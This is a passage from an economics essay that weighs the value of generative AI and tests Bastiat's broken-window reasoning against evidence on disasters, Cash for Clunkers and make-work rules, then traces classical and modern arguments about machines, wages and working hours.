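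Measuring the surplus means finding out what people would accept to go without. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a curve to the share who refused at each price, and the area under the curve is the average value per user:

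$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. The newest survey, from July 2026, found $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the increase over those months came from new users. The year's rise of $67 billion is about 0.3 percent of net domestic product, which was $24.5 trillion in 2024. For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025.

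A small group of users accounts for much of the total. Half of all users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and in an earlier survey that Collis presented, 44 percent would have done so for a dollar. But 12 percent refused $500. The calculation counts each of them as valuing AI at $500, which contributes about $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may depend on AI for their living and value it at far more than $500, and others may refuse every such offer in a survey.

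Nobody in the survey had to carry out their choice, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list hypothetical answers among the limitations of their study. This casts more doubt on the $183 billion level than on its growth, since people probably overstate by a similar amount each time. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economist's blog, instead assumes that the AI estimates used a method similar to that of the earlier GDP-B experiments, in which participants might really have had to give up the product.

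Adding the surplus to GDP could also count some benefits twice. Nearly half of the respondents used AI at work, and if a consultant values her chatbot because it helps her win contracts, those contracts are already in GDP. The study leaves out AI companies' profits. It also leaves out harms such as compulsive use, so a product that hurts its users could still have a large surplus.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) reports much faster growth, because it adjusts American AI production for quality, using the falling price of a given level of performance and improvements in algorithms. According to Feedbagel's summary of the paper, spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and quality-adjusted output by over 2,000 percent a year. Consumer surplus grew by 58 percent in the year to July 2026. The periods differ, and the paper's figures include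 business use and the training of new models. Even so, the wide gap suggests that the value users get from AI rises much more slowly than the amount they get, much as a household that suddenly had twenty times as much tap water would not be twenty times better off.

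## Checking against real cases of destruction and required work

Researchers can check whether, as Bastiat's accounting implies, a society that loses useful things, or pays for work it doesn't need, ends up poorer than it would otherwise have been. The likely exceptions are slumps, when workers and money are idle, and places where something had stopped owners from replacing old buildings or machines.

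Most of the evidence is about income, because few places keep good records of their wealth. Income can rise during rebuilding while wealth is still below its old level, so a rise soon after a disaster is weak evidence that a place has recovered its losses. A fall in income that lasts for decades is strong evidence that rebuilding did not make up the loss.

### Cyclones and national income

Economists have made four predictions about income per head after a disaster. It might run above its old trend because rebuilding creates demand. It might dip and then end up above the trend because the new equipment is better. It might also dip and return to the trend, or stay below it for good. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, tested all four using data on tropical cyclones.

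Hsiang and Jina used weather records to reconstruct how much cyclone wind every country experienced in each year from 1950 to 2008, and matched it to growth in GDP per head from 1970. Countries in the path of cyclones differ from other countries in many ways, so they compared each country with itself. Whether a storm hits the Philippines hard in one year and misses it the next is a matter of luck, so the storms probably caused any lasting change in growth after the bad years. Hsiang and Jina also removed each country's long-run trend and anything that affected all countries in the same year.

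Their measure of a storm year is wind speed averaged over the country's whole area. The effect on income *j* years later is

*wind speed × (β₀ + β₁ + … + βⱼ)*

where each β is the change in annual growth that many years after one extra metre per second of wind. Growth stays slightly below normal for about fifteen years, and by then the βs add up to −0.38 percent. A bad year, with 19.5 metres per second, therefore lowers income per head by 19.5 × 0.38 = 7.4 percent, or 3.7 years of average growth. Hsiang and Jina set their results beside published estimates for other shocks:

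| Event | Loss of income per head | Years after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone year one standard deviation worse | 3.6% | 20 |
| Currency crisis | 4.0% | 10 |
| Cyclone year at the 90th percentile | 7.4% | 20 |
| Banking crisis | 7.5% | 10 |
| Cyclone year at the 99th percentile | 14.9% | 20 |

Income had not recovered twenty years after a cyclone, in rich countries or poor ones. The losses were larger in countries with less experience of cyclones, which had presumably done less to prepare. Construction often booms visibly for a year or two after a storm, but a loss of half a percentage point of growth a year is hard to spot.

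An estimate of twenty years of after-effects from 39 years of GDP data depends heavily on the country-specific trends. Hsiang and Jina found much the same result without those trends, and with a second source of GDP figures, which makes the estimate more credible. Their simulations of a world without cyclones are less convincing. The simulations imply that cyclones explain a gap of 6.2 percentage points between the annual growth rates of China and the Philippines, which is more than the actual gap of 5.6 points, and Hsiang and Jina themselves advise caution. Adding the value of ruined factories to the lost income would also be double counting, because a factory's value comes from what it would have produced.

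### American counties after a disaster

The evidence from within the United States looks more favourable to Saint-Chamans. Roth Tran and Wilson (2024), in *The Local Economic Impact of Natural Disasters*, studied counties that the federal government declared major disaster areas between 1980 and 2017. They estimated what would have happened without each disaster from the county's own earlier growth and from other counties in the same region at the same time. Eight years after an average disaster, the county differed from that estimate as follows:

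| | Difference after eight years |
|---|---|
| Income per head | +0.5% |
| Average weekly wage | nearly +0.6% |
| House prices | +1.3% |
| Construction jobs | nearly +3% |
| All private jobs outside farming | about zero |
| Population | about zero |

The income gain was only about 0.2 percent for the first several years, and the gains over all eight years add up to roughly 2 percent of one year's income. If people in the county earn $50,000 each, that is about $1,000 per person. A disaster that did more damage than that would leave them worse off, even if they had earned the extra income without extra work or expense.

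Much of the income gain probably came from outside the county. Income rose most after the disasters that did the most damage in dollars, which also bring more federal aid and larger insurance payouts. After the costliest 1 percent of disasters, it rose by over 3 percent in the long run. When Roth Tran and Wilson ranked hurricanes by wind speed instead, the strongest brought no long-run gain, though wind speed is a rougher guide to damage because it misses flooding. Floods made up 60 percent of the disasters and did not raise income either. American home insurance has generally covered wind damage but not floods.

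Disasters before 1988, when Congress expanded federal aid, show no long-run gain, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between the periods before and after. *The Effect of Natural Disasters on Economic Activity in US Counties* (Boustan, Kahn and colleagues, 2017) covers 1920 to 2010, mostly before that expansion. It found that severe disasters raised a county's out-migration rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered house prices or rents by 2.5 to 5 percent. These findings fit the explanation that long-run gains come from aid, but nobody has proved this, because aid follows damage so closely that Roth Tran and Wilson could not separate their effects.

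They then checked whether the gain came at other counties' expense. Income tended to rise in counties less than 200 miles from a disaster and to fall in those 200 to 399 miles away. Within 600 miles, the overall effect after eight years was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. One possible reason is that builders and public money went to the damaged county instead of its neighbours.

Even that test misses part of the cost. If taxpayers and insurance customers all over the country pay for the rebuilding, damaged and undamaged counties both become a little poorer, and comparing them doesn't show that shared loss. This is one reason Roth Tran and Wilson's results can be right for counties while Hsiang and Jina's are right for countries. Another is that the average disaster in the American study is far milder than a cyclone that sweeps a whole nation.

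Some people within the county also lose out even when its averages rise. The poverty rate did not fall, so the extra income may have gone to people who were already comfortable. Some poorer residents may have left, and a shift towards better-paid industries explains about a fifth of the rise in wages. Higher house prices help owners and hurt renters. Roth Tran and Wilson did not assess whether people were better off overall.

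A rebound in national growth can mislead in the same way. When Hurricanes Harvey and Irma struck in 2017, Goldman Sachs cut its growth forecast for the third quarter by 0.8 percentage points and raised the next three by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Impact of Hurricanes Harvey and Irma*. The Service noted that the increases, which add up to more than the cut, erased the reduction in growth. But these are annual rates, so output would still have been about 0.2 percent below the old forecast in the third quarter, 0.1 percent below in the fourth and 0.05 percent below in the first quarter of 2018, before rising slightly above it. The lost output comes to about $15 billion. The storms also did an estimated $85 billion to $130 billion of property damage, which GDP leaves out.

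### The Boston fire of 1872

The strongest case that a disaster can be profitable is the fire that destroyed a large part of downtown Boston in November 1872 and killed 13 people. Economists Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston studied it using the city's property tax records, and the American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017) describes their findings.

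Boston was growing fast and had few rules about buildings. Many downtown buildings dated from when the city was smaller and poorer. An owner who put up a fine new building paid the whole cost, but the neighbours shared the benefit, and the building earned little extra rent on a shabby street. So each owner waited for the others to rebuild first. After the fire everyone had to rebuild at the same time, and each could expect good buildings next door.

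To test whether new buildings alone made land more valuable, Hornbeck and Keniston compared the Great Fire with earlier fires that had burned single buildings. If new buildings were enough, a plot should have gained value after any fire. Land values typically did not rise after the small fires, but they did after the Great Fire, both in the burned area and on nearby blocks. The total increase was about $13 million, and the destroyed buildings had been worth about $12 million. By 1882, buildings in the burned area were worth 67 percent more than they would have been without the fire.

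The 67 percent is not a net gain, because the owners had to pay for the better buildings. The land values are more useful here. What a buyer will pay for an empty plot is roughly the value of the building that could stand there minus the cost of putting it up, so the $13 million already allows for the bricks and the bricklayers. In millions of dollars, the account is

13 − 12 = +1

This is the kind of profit that Saint-Chamans claimed for London, and it even comes to a million. But the figure leaves out the deaths and the goods lost inside the buildings. Some of the rise in land values may also have come from businesses that would otherwise have paid for good premises elsewhere in the city or in other cities. Because the gain is only a million, any of these could turn it into a loss.

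The stronger finding is that old buildings worth $12 million had been preventing improvements worth at least as much. As with the street of timber houses, building rules or an agreement among the owners could have brought the same gain without a fire. But agreements were hard to reach, even when the city centre lay empty. An attempt to gather the bootmakers on one street mostly failed, and landowners mostly resisted the city's efforts to take land for wider streets.

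The explanation should apply only to growing places, since owners in a shrinking town have no reason to want bigger buildings. Roth Tran and Wilson checked this in their modern data and found that house prices rose after disasters in counties where they had already been rising, but not in counties where they had been falling.

### Cash for Clunkers

In the summer of 2009, the American government paid people to have working cars destroyed. The Car Allowance Rebate System, known as Cash for Clunkers, gave buyers of new, more economical cars $3,500 or $4,500 off for handing over an old car to be scrapped. The old car had to be driveable, do 18 miles per gallon or less, and have been registered and insured in the owner's name for the past year. The government spent $2.85 billion on about 678,000 cars.

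Supporters of Cash for Clunkers made a Keynesian case for it. Blinder, who had warned that making workers less productive leads to poverty, proposed the scheme in 2008, when car sales were falling. Christina Romer, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and her colleague Christopher Carroll defended it in 2010, arguing that it got thrifty people to spend. In terms of Bastiat's story, they were arguing that Jacques would otherwise have kept the money in his drawer. The scheme was also meant to get cars that used a lot of fuel off the road.

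Mian and Sufi (2010), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, measured how long the extra spending lasted. They counted the eligible old cars in 957 American cities as of summer 2008, before the scheme existed, and compared cities with many such cars to cities with few. In July and August 2009 the scheme led people to buy about 360,000 cars they would not have bought in those months. (The published version, *The effects of fiscal stimulus*, gives 370,000.) Over the following months, people in the cities with many clunkers bought fewer cars than people in the others, and by the end of March 2010 the difference in total purchases had almost vanished. The Council of Economic Advisers had expected this reversal to take five years.

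Mian and Sufi found no effect on employment, house prices or missed loan payments in the cities with many clunkers. Employment did improve somewhat in cities with many car workers, but the government had also just rescued General Motors and Chrysler. Because they compared cities with each other, they would have missed a benefit that reached every city equally. Anyone who believes in such a benefit has to explain why it was no larger in the cities where the most cars were sold.

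The fuel rules also undermined the effort to raise spending. Hoekstra, Puller and West (2017), in *Cash for Corollas*, used records of all households in Texas to compare those whose old car did 18 miles per gallon with those whose car did 19. The two groups were alike in most ways, but only the first could get the rebate. They found that nearly 60 percent of buyers who used the scheme would have bought a new car during the two months it ran anyway. The rest bought at most eight months early. Ten months after the scheme began, households in the 18 and 19 mpg groups were equally likely to have bought a car.

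The households that could use the rebate had spent less, however. Economical cars are usually smaller and cheaper, and the most popular choice was the Toyota Corolla. The average buyer under the scheme spent about $7,600 less than he or she would have done without it:

677,000 × $7,600 ≈ $5.1 billion

A $3 billion scheme to help car makers cost them about $5 billion in sales within a year, assuming that owners of much less fuel-efficient cars reacted in the same way as owners of cars near the limit. If the scheme affected spending only by people whose old cars did 17 or 18 miles per gallon, the loss is still nearly $2 billion. Hoekstra and colleagues did not estimate the effect on the whole economy, and buyers may have spent some of the $7,600 on other things.

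Lower sales are a loss to car makers, and society's account is different. Smaller cars take less labour and material to build, so assume that buyers who chose them lost about as much as they saved. Taxpayers' money went to the buyers, so it cancels out. The early purchases only moved production by a few months. What remains is the destroyed car on one side and cleaner air on the other, which Hoekstra and colleagues value at $253 per rebate:

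*change in wealth per car = $253 − value of the scrapped car*

A car that its owner was still insuring and driving was very likely worth more than $253. If the average car had $1,500 worth of driving left, the loss is $1,247 per car, or about $840 million in total. Raising $2.85 billion in taxes would add roughly $710 million to that loss, at the OMB's rate of 25 cents per dollar.

The best defence of the scrappage programme is that car workers were idle in 2009. That is a reason to sell more cars, though not to crush the old ones. But there was little extra work. Copeland and Kahn, cited by Hoekstra and colleagues, found that production rose by less than half as much as sales, because dealers sold cars they already had.

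*Cash for Clunkers*, Gayer and Parker's evaluation for the Brookings Institution, also found only a small increase in employment. It estimated a cost of $1.4 million per job created, compared with $95,000 for more aid to unemployed people and $80,000 for a payroll tax cut for firms that hire, according to Electronic Design's *“Cash for clunkers” found less than optimal*. At those rates, the program's $2.85 billion created about 2,000 jobs, and the same money spent on aid to unemployed people would have created 30,000.

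### Jobs that governments and contracts require

Public employment schemes destroy nothing, so they ought to do better than scrapping cars. But the evidence doesn't support the claim, often made by supporters, that they lead to ordinary jobs by keeping people in the habit of working and giving them something to show an employer. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combines more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people in many countries, most of which compare participants' later employment with that of similar people who didn't take part. Public-sector jobs had almost no effect on people's later chances of work, or made them worse, however long the researchers followed them. Training programmes did little at first but helped after two or three years.

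This is evidence against make-work as a route into other jobs. A scheme could still be worthwhile for what the workers produce and for gains in well-being like those of the Rohingya refugees, but its supporters should not promise better jobs afterwards.

Staffing rules make private firms employ people whom customers might not choose to pay for. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, and Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 to 2023. In *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017), Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek used American census records from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar stations without self-service. They point out that customers had taken over some of the work, so the reduction in staff overstates the labour saved.

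If a gas station attendant earns $18 an hour and spends four minutes on each car, the service costs $1.20. When a driver would pay only 50 cents to stay in the car on a cold morning, each fill loses 70 cents, assuming the attendant could find other work at the same pay. A driver with a disability might value the help at $5, but a station can sell full service to that driver without a ban on self-service. The ban therefore mainly adds customers who value the help at less than it costs. A safety benefit could still justify the rule if drivers cause more fires or spills than attendants do, which depends on accident rates rather than the number of attendants employed.

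The dispute over cranes at American ports is similar but involves much more money. In February 2025, East and Gulf coast dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association ratified a contract that runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and allows employers to introduce semi-automated equipment only if they guarantee jobs for union members. The union argues that automated cranes are no faster than skilled crews and that remote systems expose ports to hackers. Employers reply that the equipment moves more containers across the same land and keeps people away from heavy moving machinery.

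Both sides therefore argue that their approach is safer, and the contract is make-work only to the extent that the extra person does nothing useful. If a guaranteed worker costs $150,000 a year, the job pays for itself when the worker prevents at least that much in accidents and delays that the machine would have caused. If the worker prevents less, shippers and their customers pay the difference, unless the worker would otherwise have been unemployed.

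Even then the union has a reason to insist on keeping the work, because most of the loss from ending it would fall on its members, and a promise of jobs is easier to enforce than a promise of compensation. But employers can buy out such rules. In 1960, shipping companies on the West Coast agreed to pay into a fund for dockworkers' pensions and guaranteed wages, and in return the union gave up many of the rules that had kept extra men on the docks.

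## Following the labour and money that a machine saves

A country's gain from a deal like the one on the West Coast docks depends on what the men no longer needed do next and where the money saved on them goes. Bastiat traced both in his chapter on machines, using the smallest example he could.

Jacques Bonhomme pays two workers a franc each. He then devises a system of ropes and weights that halves the labour needed, so he dismisses one worker and saves a franc. He spends that franc on something else, and whoever supplies it needs labour, so the dismissed man has a job again. The crowd concludes that progress makes workers poor because it sees the dismissal and overlooks the franc.

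Bastiat then supposes that other producers compete with Jacques, who has to cut his price by a franc. The customer now has the spare franc instead of Jacques.

| | Before the device | Device, old price | Device, lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on the original job | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Who spends the saved franc | – | Jacques | the customer |
| Workers on something new | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What society gets | the original product | the original product and 1 franc's worth of something else | the same |

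By the account used for the window, the second man's new work is worth one franc and the ropes cost next to nothing:

1 − 0 − 0 = +1 franc

The glazier's afternoon only put back what Jacques had that morning, whereas the dismissed worker's day adds something new.

### Why it doesn't matter how many hats people buy

Defenders of machines in 1850 usually argued that cheaper goods sell in greater numbers, so a trade still employs as many people as before, and they cited printing and spinning as examples. Bastiat also defended machines, but he rejected this argument because it implies that machines do harm wherever sales stay flat.

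Bastiat imagined a country where every man already wears a hat. A machine halves the price of hats, and nobody buys a second one. If 1,000 men each used to pay 10 francs, the hatters take in 5,000 francs less and the customers have 5,000 francs more to spend on food, clothes and furniture. Bastiat had seen the price of newspaper subscriptions fall from 80 francs to 48. Some readers might spend the 32 francs they saved on a second paper, and others on better dinners.

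Sales do matter to the hatters, because if a hat takes half the labour, the trade keeps all its workers only if it sells twice as many hats. So the popular argument is about one trade, unlike Bastiat's, which is about the whole country.

Huemer, in his Fake Nous essay, says people are completely wrong to defend new technology by listing the related jobs it will create, such as repairing harvesters or checking what an AI has written. A harvester that needs many repairers is a worse harvester, and he would prefer machines that created no such jobs. The gain from a harvester comes from what the farm workers it replaces make instead.

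### What has to happen to the franc and the worker

Bastiat's argument depends on somebody spending the franc that a machine saves, and he writes that a saving "is always spent". Unspent savings don't create jobs, so his argument is weaker in a slump, when people hold on to more of their money. It would also be weaker if rich owners didn't spend what AI saves them.

Somebody also has to spend the saved franc on labour. If Jacques's customer uses it to run another machine, most of it may go to the owners of coal mines and land. Those owners will spend it in turn, but each time it is spent, some of it can again go on things that take little labour to produce.

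The dismissed man must also be able to do the new job, and most English handloom weavers could not. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how a smaller number of lower-paid power-loom workers displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers within a few decades. The weavers had few other options, and their real wages fell steeply. Bastiat's calculation still gives a net gain if other people fill the new jobs, but the dismissed workers bear the loss.

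### Ricardo changes his mind

The English economist David Ricardo once held the view that Bastiat later popularised. He withdrew it in 1821, in a chapter he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Ricardo imagines a capitalist who owns £7,000 of buildings and tools, and £13,000 of food and other necessities that he uses to pay his workers for a year. They produce £15,000 of necessities, so he can pay them again and keep £2,000 as profit. One year he sets half the workers to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 profit.

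| | Ordinary year | After building the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | – | £7,500 |
| Necessities left to pay workers | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| The capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Ricardo's capitalist is as rich as before, but he can hire fewer than half as many people because he has put the workers' pay into the machine. Jacques, by contrast, had a franc left over because his ropes were free. A smaller team using the machine now produces £7,500 a year, which is enough to pay them and leave the capitalist his profit, so he has no reason to care that total output has halved. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often hurt them was not "prejudice and error".

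He also limited the conclusion, because in practice inventions come gradually and owners mostly pay for machines out of new savings instead of existing wages. Cheaper goods make it easier to save, so in time there is enough capital to employ everyone again. He warned against discouraging machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

### Marx's carpet factory

In *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital*, Karl Marx attacked economists who held that a machine always frees enough money to rehire the workers it displaces. In his example, a carpet manufacturer employs 100 men at £30 a year, then dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine, leaving none to rehire them. If the machine costs only £1,000, the other £500 would employ about 16 of the 50, or fewer if some of it goes to materials.

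This is true of the year in which the manufacturer buys the machine. But if it wore out after a year, he would have spent £1,500 to save £1,500 and would have had no reason to buy it. If it lasts ten years, he sets aside £150 a year to replace it and has £1,350 a year left to spend, or his customers do once competition lowers the price of carpets. That is enough to pay 45 men.

Marx makes a better point about the displaced men. Years of narrow work had left them worth little outside their old trade, so they could enter only overcrowded, badly paid ones. Young people starting work each year would fill most of the good vacancies first. He thought most of the men first displaced would "starve and perish" during the transition.

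### Wicksell's falling wages

Early in the twentieth century, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell agreed with Ricardo that a machine can hurt workers but denied that it would lower output. He argued that dismissed workers accept lower wages, so other employers find it worthwhile to hire them.

In his example, ten estates each employ 100 labourers at 500 shillings a year and grow crops worth 100,000 shillings. One owner adopts a method that needs only 50 labourers. His crop falls to 77,500 shillings, but his profit rises from 50,000 to 52,500. The dismissed men look for work on all ten estates. Each extra man on an estate adds less to the crop than the one before (500 shillings for the first, 490 for the second and so on). Wages drop to 450 shillings, and everyone has a job again.

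The last column of the table uses the same figures but holds wages at 500 shillings, so each estate takes on only one more man.

| Shillings a year, all ten estates | Before | Wages fall to 450 | Wages stay at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers with work | 1,000 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Output | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500 | 982,500 |
| Paid in wages | 500,000 | 450,000 | 480,000 |
| Left for the landowners | 500,000 | 551,500 | 502,500 |

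Output rises if wages can fall, as Wicksell argued, and falls if they can't, as Ricardo feared. Where output rises, society gains 1,500 shillings overall, but workers lose 50,000 and landowners gain 51,500. The landowners could give every labourer 50 shillings a year and still be better off, though nothing in the market makes them do so. Humphrey (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, likewise concludes from Wicksell that innovation benefits everyone if owners share the profits.

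### The lump of labour fallacy

The lump of labour fallacy is the belief that a country has a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. The economist David Schloss named it in 1891, when he wrote about workmen who thought it wrong to produce too much because they would be taking work from others.

Huemer argues that people who fear that machines cause unemployment wrongly assume total output is fixed. He thinks it is closer to the truth to treat total employment as fixed, so that when a machine halves the labour needed, the same people produce more. About as many people want jobs as before, and there is hardly any limit to what people want to buy. More than 90 percent of people farmed in the Middle Ages and under 5 percent do now, yet the roughly 85 percent no longer needed on farms are not unemployed.

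But economists also wrongly accuse people of this fallacy. Ricardo and Wicksell never assumed a fixed amount of work, and neither does someone who says that a machine will lower wages, or that a particular weaver will never earn as much again. Someone who fears that machines will also do the new work accepts that there will be new work. In a slump, spending does limit the amount of paid work for a time. And people who want shorter hours for the sake of more free time need not assume anything about the amount of work.

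### A $20 task at $19 or at $2

Most machines cost more than a few ropes. Suppose a company pays a clerk $20 for an hour's work and then finds software that does the same work. The software might cost $19 or $2, including the computers, electricity and engineers' time. Either way, the company buys it and the clerk loses the hour of work.

If the clerk finds another job worth $20 an hour, society gains the new work and gives up whatever the software's resources would otherwise have produced:

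20 − 19 − 0 = +$1

20 − 2 − 0 = +$18

The result changes if the clerk's next job is worth less, or if there isn't one. The last row of the table values free time at a third of the old pay.

| What the clerk does next | Software costs $19 | Software costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work worth $20 an hour | +$1 | +$18 |
| Work worth $15 an hour | −$4 | +$13 |
| Nothing | −$12.33 | +$4.67 |

The company compares the cost of the software with the clerk's wage. Society should compare it with the clerk's shadow wage, which is the value of whatever the clerk would do instead. The company can therefore save a dollar on software that makes the country poorer, if the software costs more than the shadow wage. The $2 software is worth having even if the clerk never works again, because other people gain $18 an hour while the clerk loses $13.33, which is $20 of pay minus $6.67 worth of free time.

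Bastiat's argument is weakest when a machine saves little money. In his example, the saved franc was the second man's entire wage. The buyer of the $19 software saves one dollar, enough to pay for three minutes of somebody's time. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such cases "so-so" technologies. They worry more about these than about brilliant machines, because so-so technologies displace as many people but create little new spending to employ them.

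### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat an economy as a long list of tasks. Employers give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, writes the rule for a task *j* as

*w* ÷ *L*(*j*) < *c* ÷ *A*(*j*)

where *w* is the hourly wage, *c* is the price of a unit of computing, and *L*(*j*) and *A*(*j*) are how much of the task an hour of labour and a unit of computing get done. People do the task when the left side is smaller.

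A better machine has two effects on workers. The displacement effect is the pay they lose on tasks that machines take over. The productivity effect is the extra demand for their remaining work, because prices are lower and buyers have money left over. New products and methods also create tasks that people do better than machines, as cars did for driving instructors. This new-task effect raises demand for labour again.

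Suppose a country spends $1,000 on 100 tasks that cost $10 each, and people do 60 of them. Machines then take over six of the 60, and buyers spread the savings evenly over the other 94 tasks. The machines cost either 95 percent or 10 percent as much as people did, as with the $19 and $2 software.

| | Before | Machines at 95% of the cost | Machines at 10% of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the six tasks | $60 | $57 | $6 |
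| Spending on the other 94 | $940 | $943 | $994 |
| Wages | $600 | $542 | $571 |
| Cost of the original 100 tasks | $1,000 | $997 | $946 |
| Wages, allowing for lower prices | $600 | $543 | $604 |

Displacement takes $60 from workers whether the machines are barely cheaper than people or much cheaper. The productivity effect gives back about $3 in the first case and about $64 in the second. In the first case, wages recover only if buyers move about $56 of their spending from machine work to new tasks for people.

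So a very cheap machine can be better for workers as a group than a mediocre one, although people usually fear the opposite. But the $604 is a total, and the people who used to do the six tasks may get none of it. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* states more generally that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make labour more productive, or with enough extra hiring in related trades.

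Machines first created work for handloom weavers and later took it away. Marx recounts that spinning machines made yarn so cheap and plentiful that the weavers could work full time, and their earnings rose. This drew people into the trade, which grew to 800,000 weavers before the power loom took over their work.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI could also take over some of the tasks in a job without ending the job. If AI takes over three of a clerk's ten tasks, the clerk might handle more claims, or the company might keep seven clerks instead of ten. Which one happens depends partly on how many more claims customers bring when the service becomes cheaper.

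### If machines could do every task

When people fear that AI will be better than them at everything, economists usually answer with comparative advantage. In Hendrickson's example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas in a day, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Adam then finds a technique that makes him ten times as productive, so he can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, more than Betty can of either. But he still gives up four carrots for each banana he grows, while she gives up only two, so Betty should keep growing bananas. Her 5 bananas save Adam enough time to grow 20 carrots.

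Adam has only one day's work to offer, whereas a company that wants another AI agent can rent more computers. Hendrickson replies that more agents drive up the price of computing, and that wages also fall relative to it, so people always keep some tasks. This shows that people would have jobs, but it sets no lower limit on their pay. Suppose $2 of computing replaces an hour of translating and $12 replaces an hour of child care. People move into child care, where they can earn at most $12 an hour. If the computing that replaces an hour of child care falls to $3, they can earn at most $3. Hendrickson concedes that comparative advantage is little comfort to people who earn only enough to survive, but he expects low wages to encourage firms to invent new tasks for people.

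Restrepo has worked out what happens in the limit. Suppose that a machine and a person can each make one basket of goods a day, and that neither needs the other:

| | People | Machines | Baskets a day | Wage, in baskets | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| Late | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Output rises fifty-fold but wages don't rise, because employers never pay a person more than the cost of the computing that would do the same work. Wages could also be lower than today's, since people now earn more for work that machines can't do and that other production depends on.

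Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ask whether an economy would ever reach that limit. In their model, machines take over harder and harder tasks. If there are always enough still harder tasks for people, wages can rise forever. If there is a hardest task and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if tasks are automated faster than new machines are built, and a shortage of a resource such as land makes the fall worse.

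Huemer expects the opposite. As machines approach being able to do everything, he writes, the value of an hour of labour "approaches infinity". That makes sense while everything else depends on the last few human tasks, but not once machines can do those too. He thinks they never will, and that if they did it would be wonderful, because a world with no demand for labour would have satisfied every desire that labour could serve. But there would also be no demand for labour if machines were cheaper than people at everything, and their output could still be scarce. Ricardo saw the difficulty in 1821, when he wrote in a letter that if machines did all the work, only people who owned or could hire one would be entitled to consume anything.

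Huemer also asks why people without robots couldn't keep trading with each other, with farmers picking fruit by hand and textile workers sewing by hand. They could if they still had land and tools. Ricardo described a farmer with a hundred men who finds that the food of fifty of them would bring him a better return if he fed it to horses. The fifty men he replaces can't go back to farming, because the horses are eating what the land grows. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior wrote that machines lower general wages in only two cases, and that one of them is this case, where a machine uses up more of the goods workers live on than it produces. The AI counterpart would be data centres that outbid households for land and electricity.

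### Taking the gain as shorter hours

People can also use the time a machine saves to work less. On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok estimates that work took up about 30 percent of an American's life in 1870 and takes up about 10 percent now, partly because people start work later in life and retire. He suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays.

Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, works through the national figures. If 150 million Americans work 1,800 hours a year, they work 270 billion hours in total. Suppose AI raises productivity by a third in ten years. They could then produce the same output in 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 hours each, which is close to the German average of 1,330. (Baker gives 180 billion and 1,200, but that would take a gain of 50 percent.)

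Growth of a third in ten years is about 2.9 percent a year. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, puts American productivity growth at roughly 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, when wages rose quickly and there was no mass unemployment. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts 1.5 percent a year for the next decade. AI may well beat that forecast, but productivity growth would have to be roughly double the forecast to exceed the postwar rate.

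Pay is the main difficulty with a shorter working week. Futurism quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich, who expects a three-day week to come with three days' pay. Someone who earns $30 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year makes $54,000. If hourly pay rises by a third along with productivity, they can make the same amount in 1,350 hours. If it doesn't rise, those hours bring in $40,500. Even with the raise, they could have kept the old hours and earned $72,000, so the 450 hours of free time cost them $18,000, and some people would rather have the money.

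Hours can fall through law as well as individual choice. In *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, Baker proposes starting overtime pay at 34 or 36 hours a week instead of 40, raising the overtime premium from 50 to 75 percent, and requiring employers to give at least two weeks of paid holiday. He adds, as a crude approximation, that 20 percent fewer hours would mean 20 percent more jobs. This assumes a fixed amount of work, and even then the figure would be 25 percent. If shorter hours raise the cost of labour, some employers will produce less or buy more machines. The proposal makes better sense as a way for people who already have jobs to take part of their gain as time off.

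### Who gets the saved money

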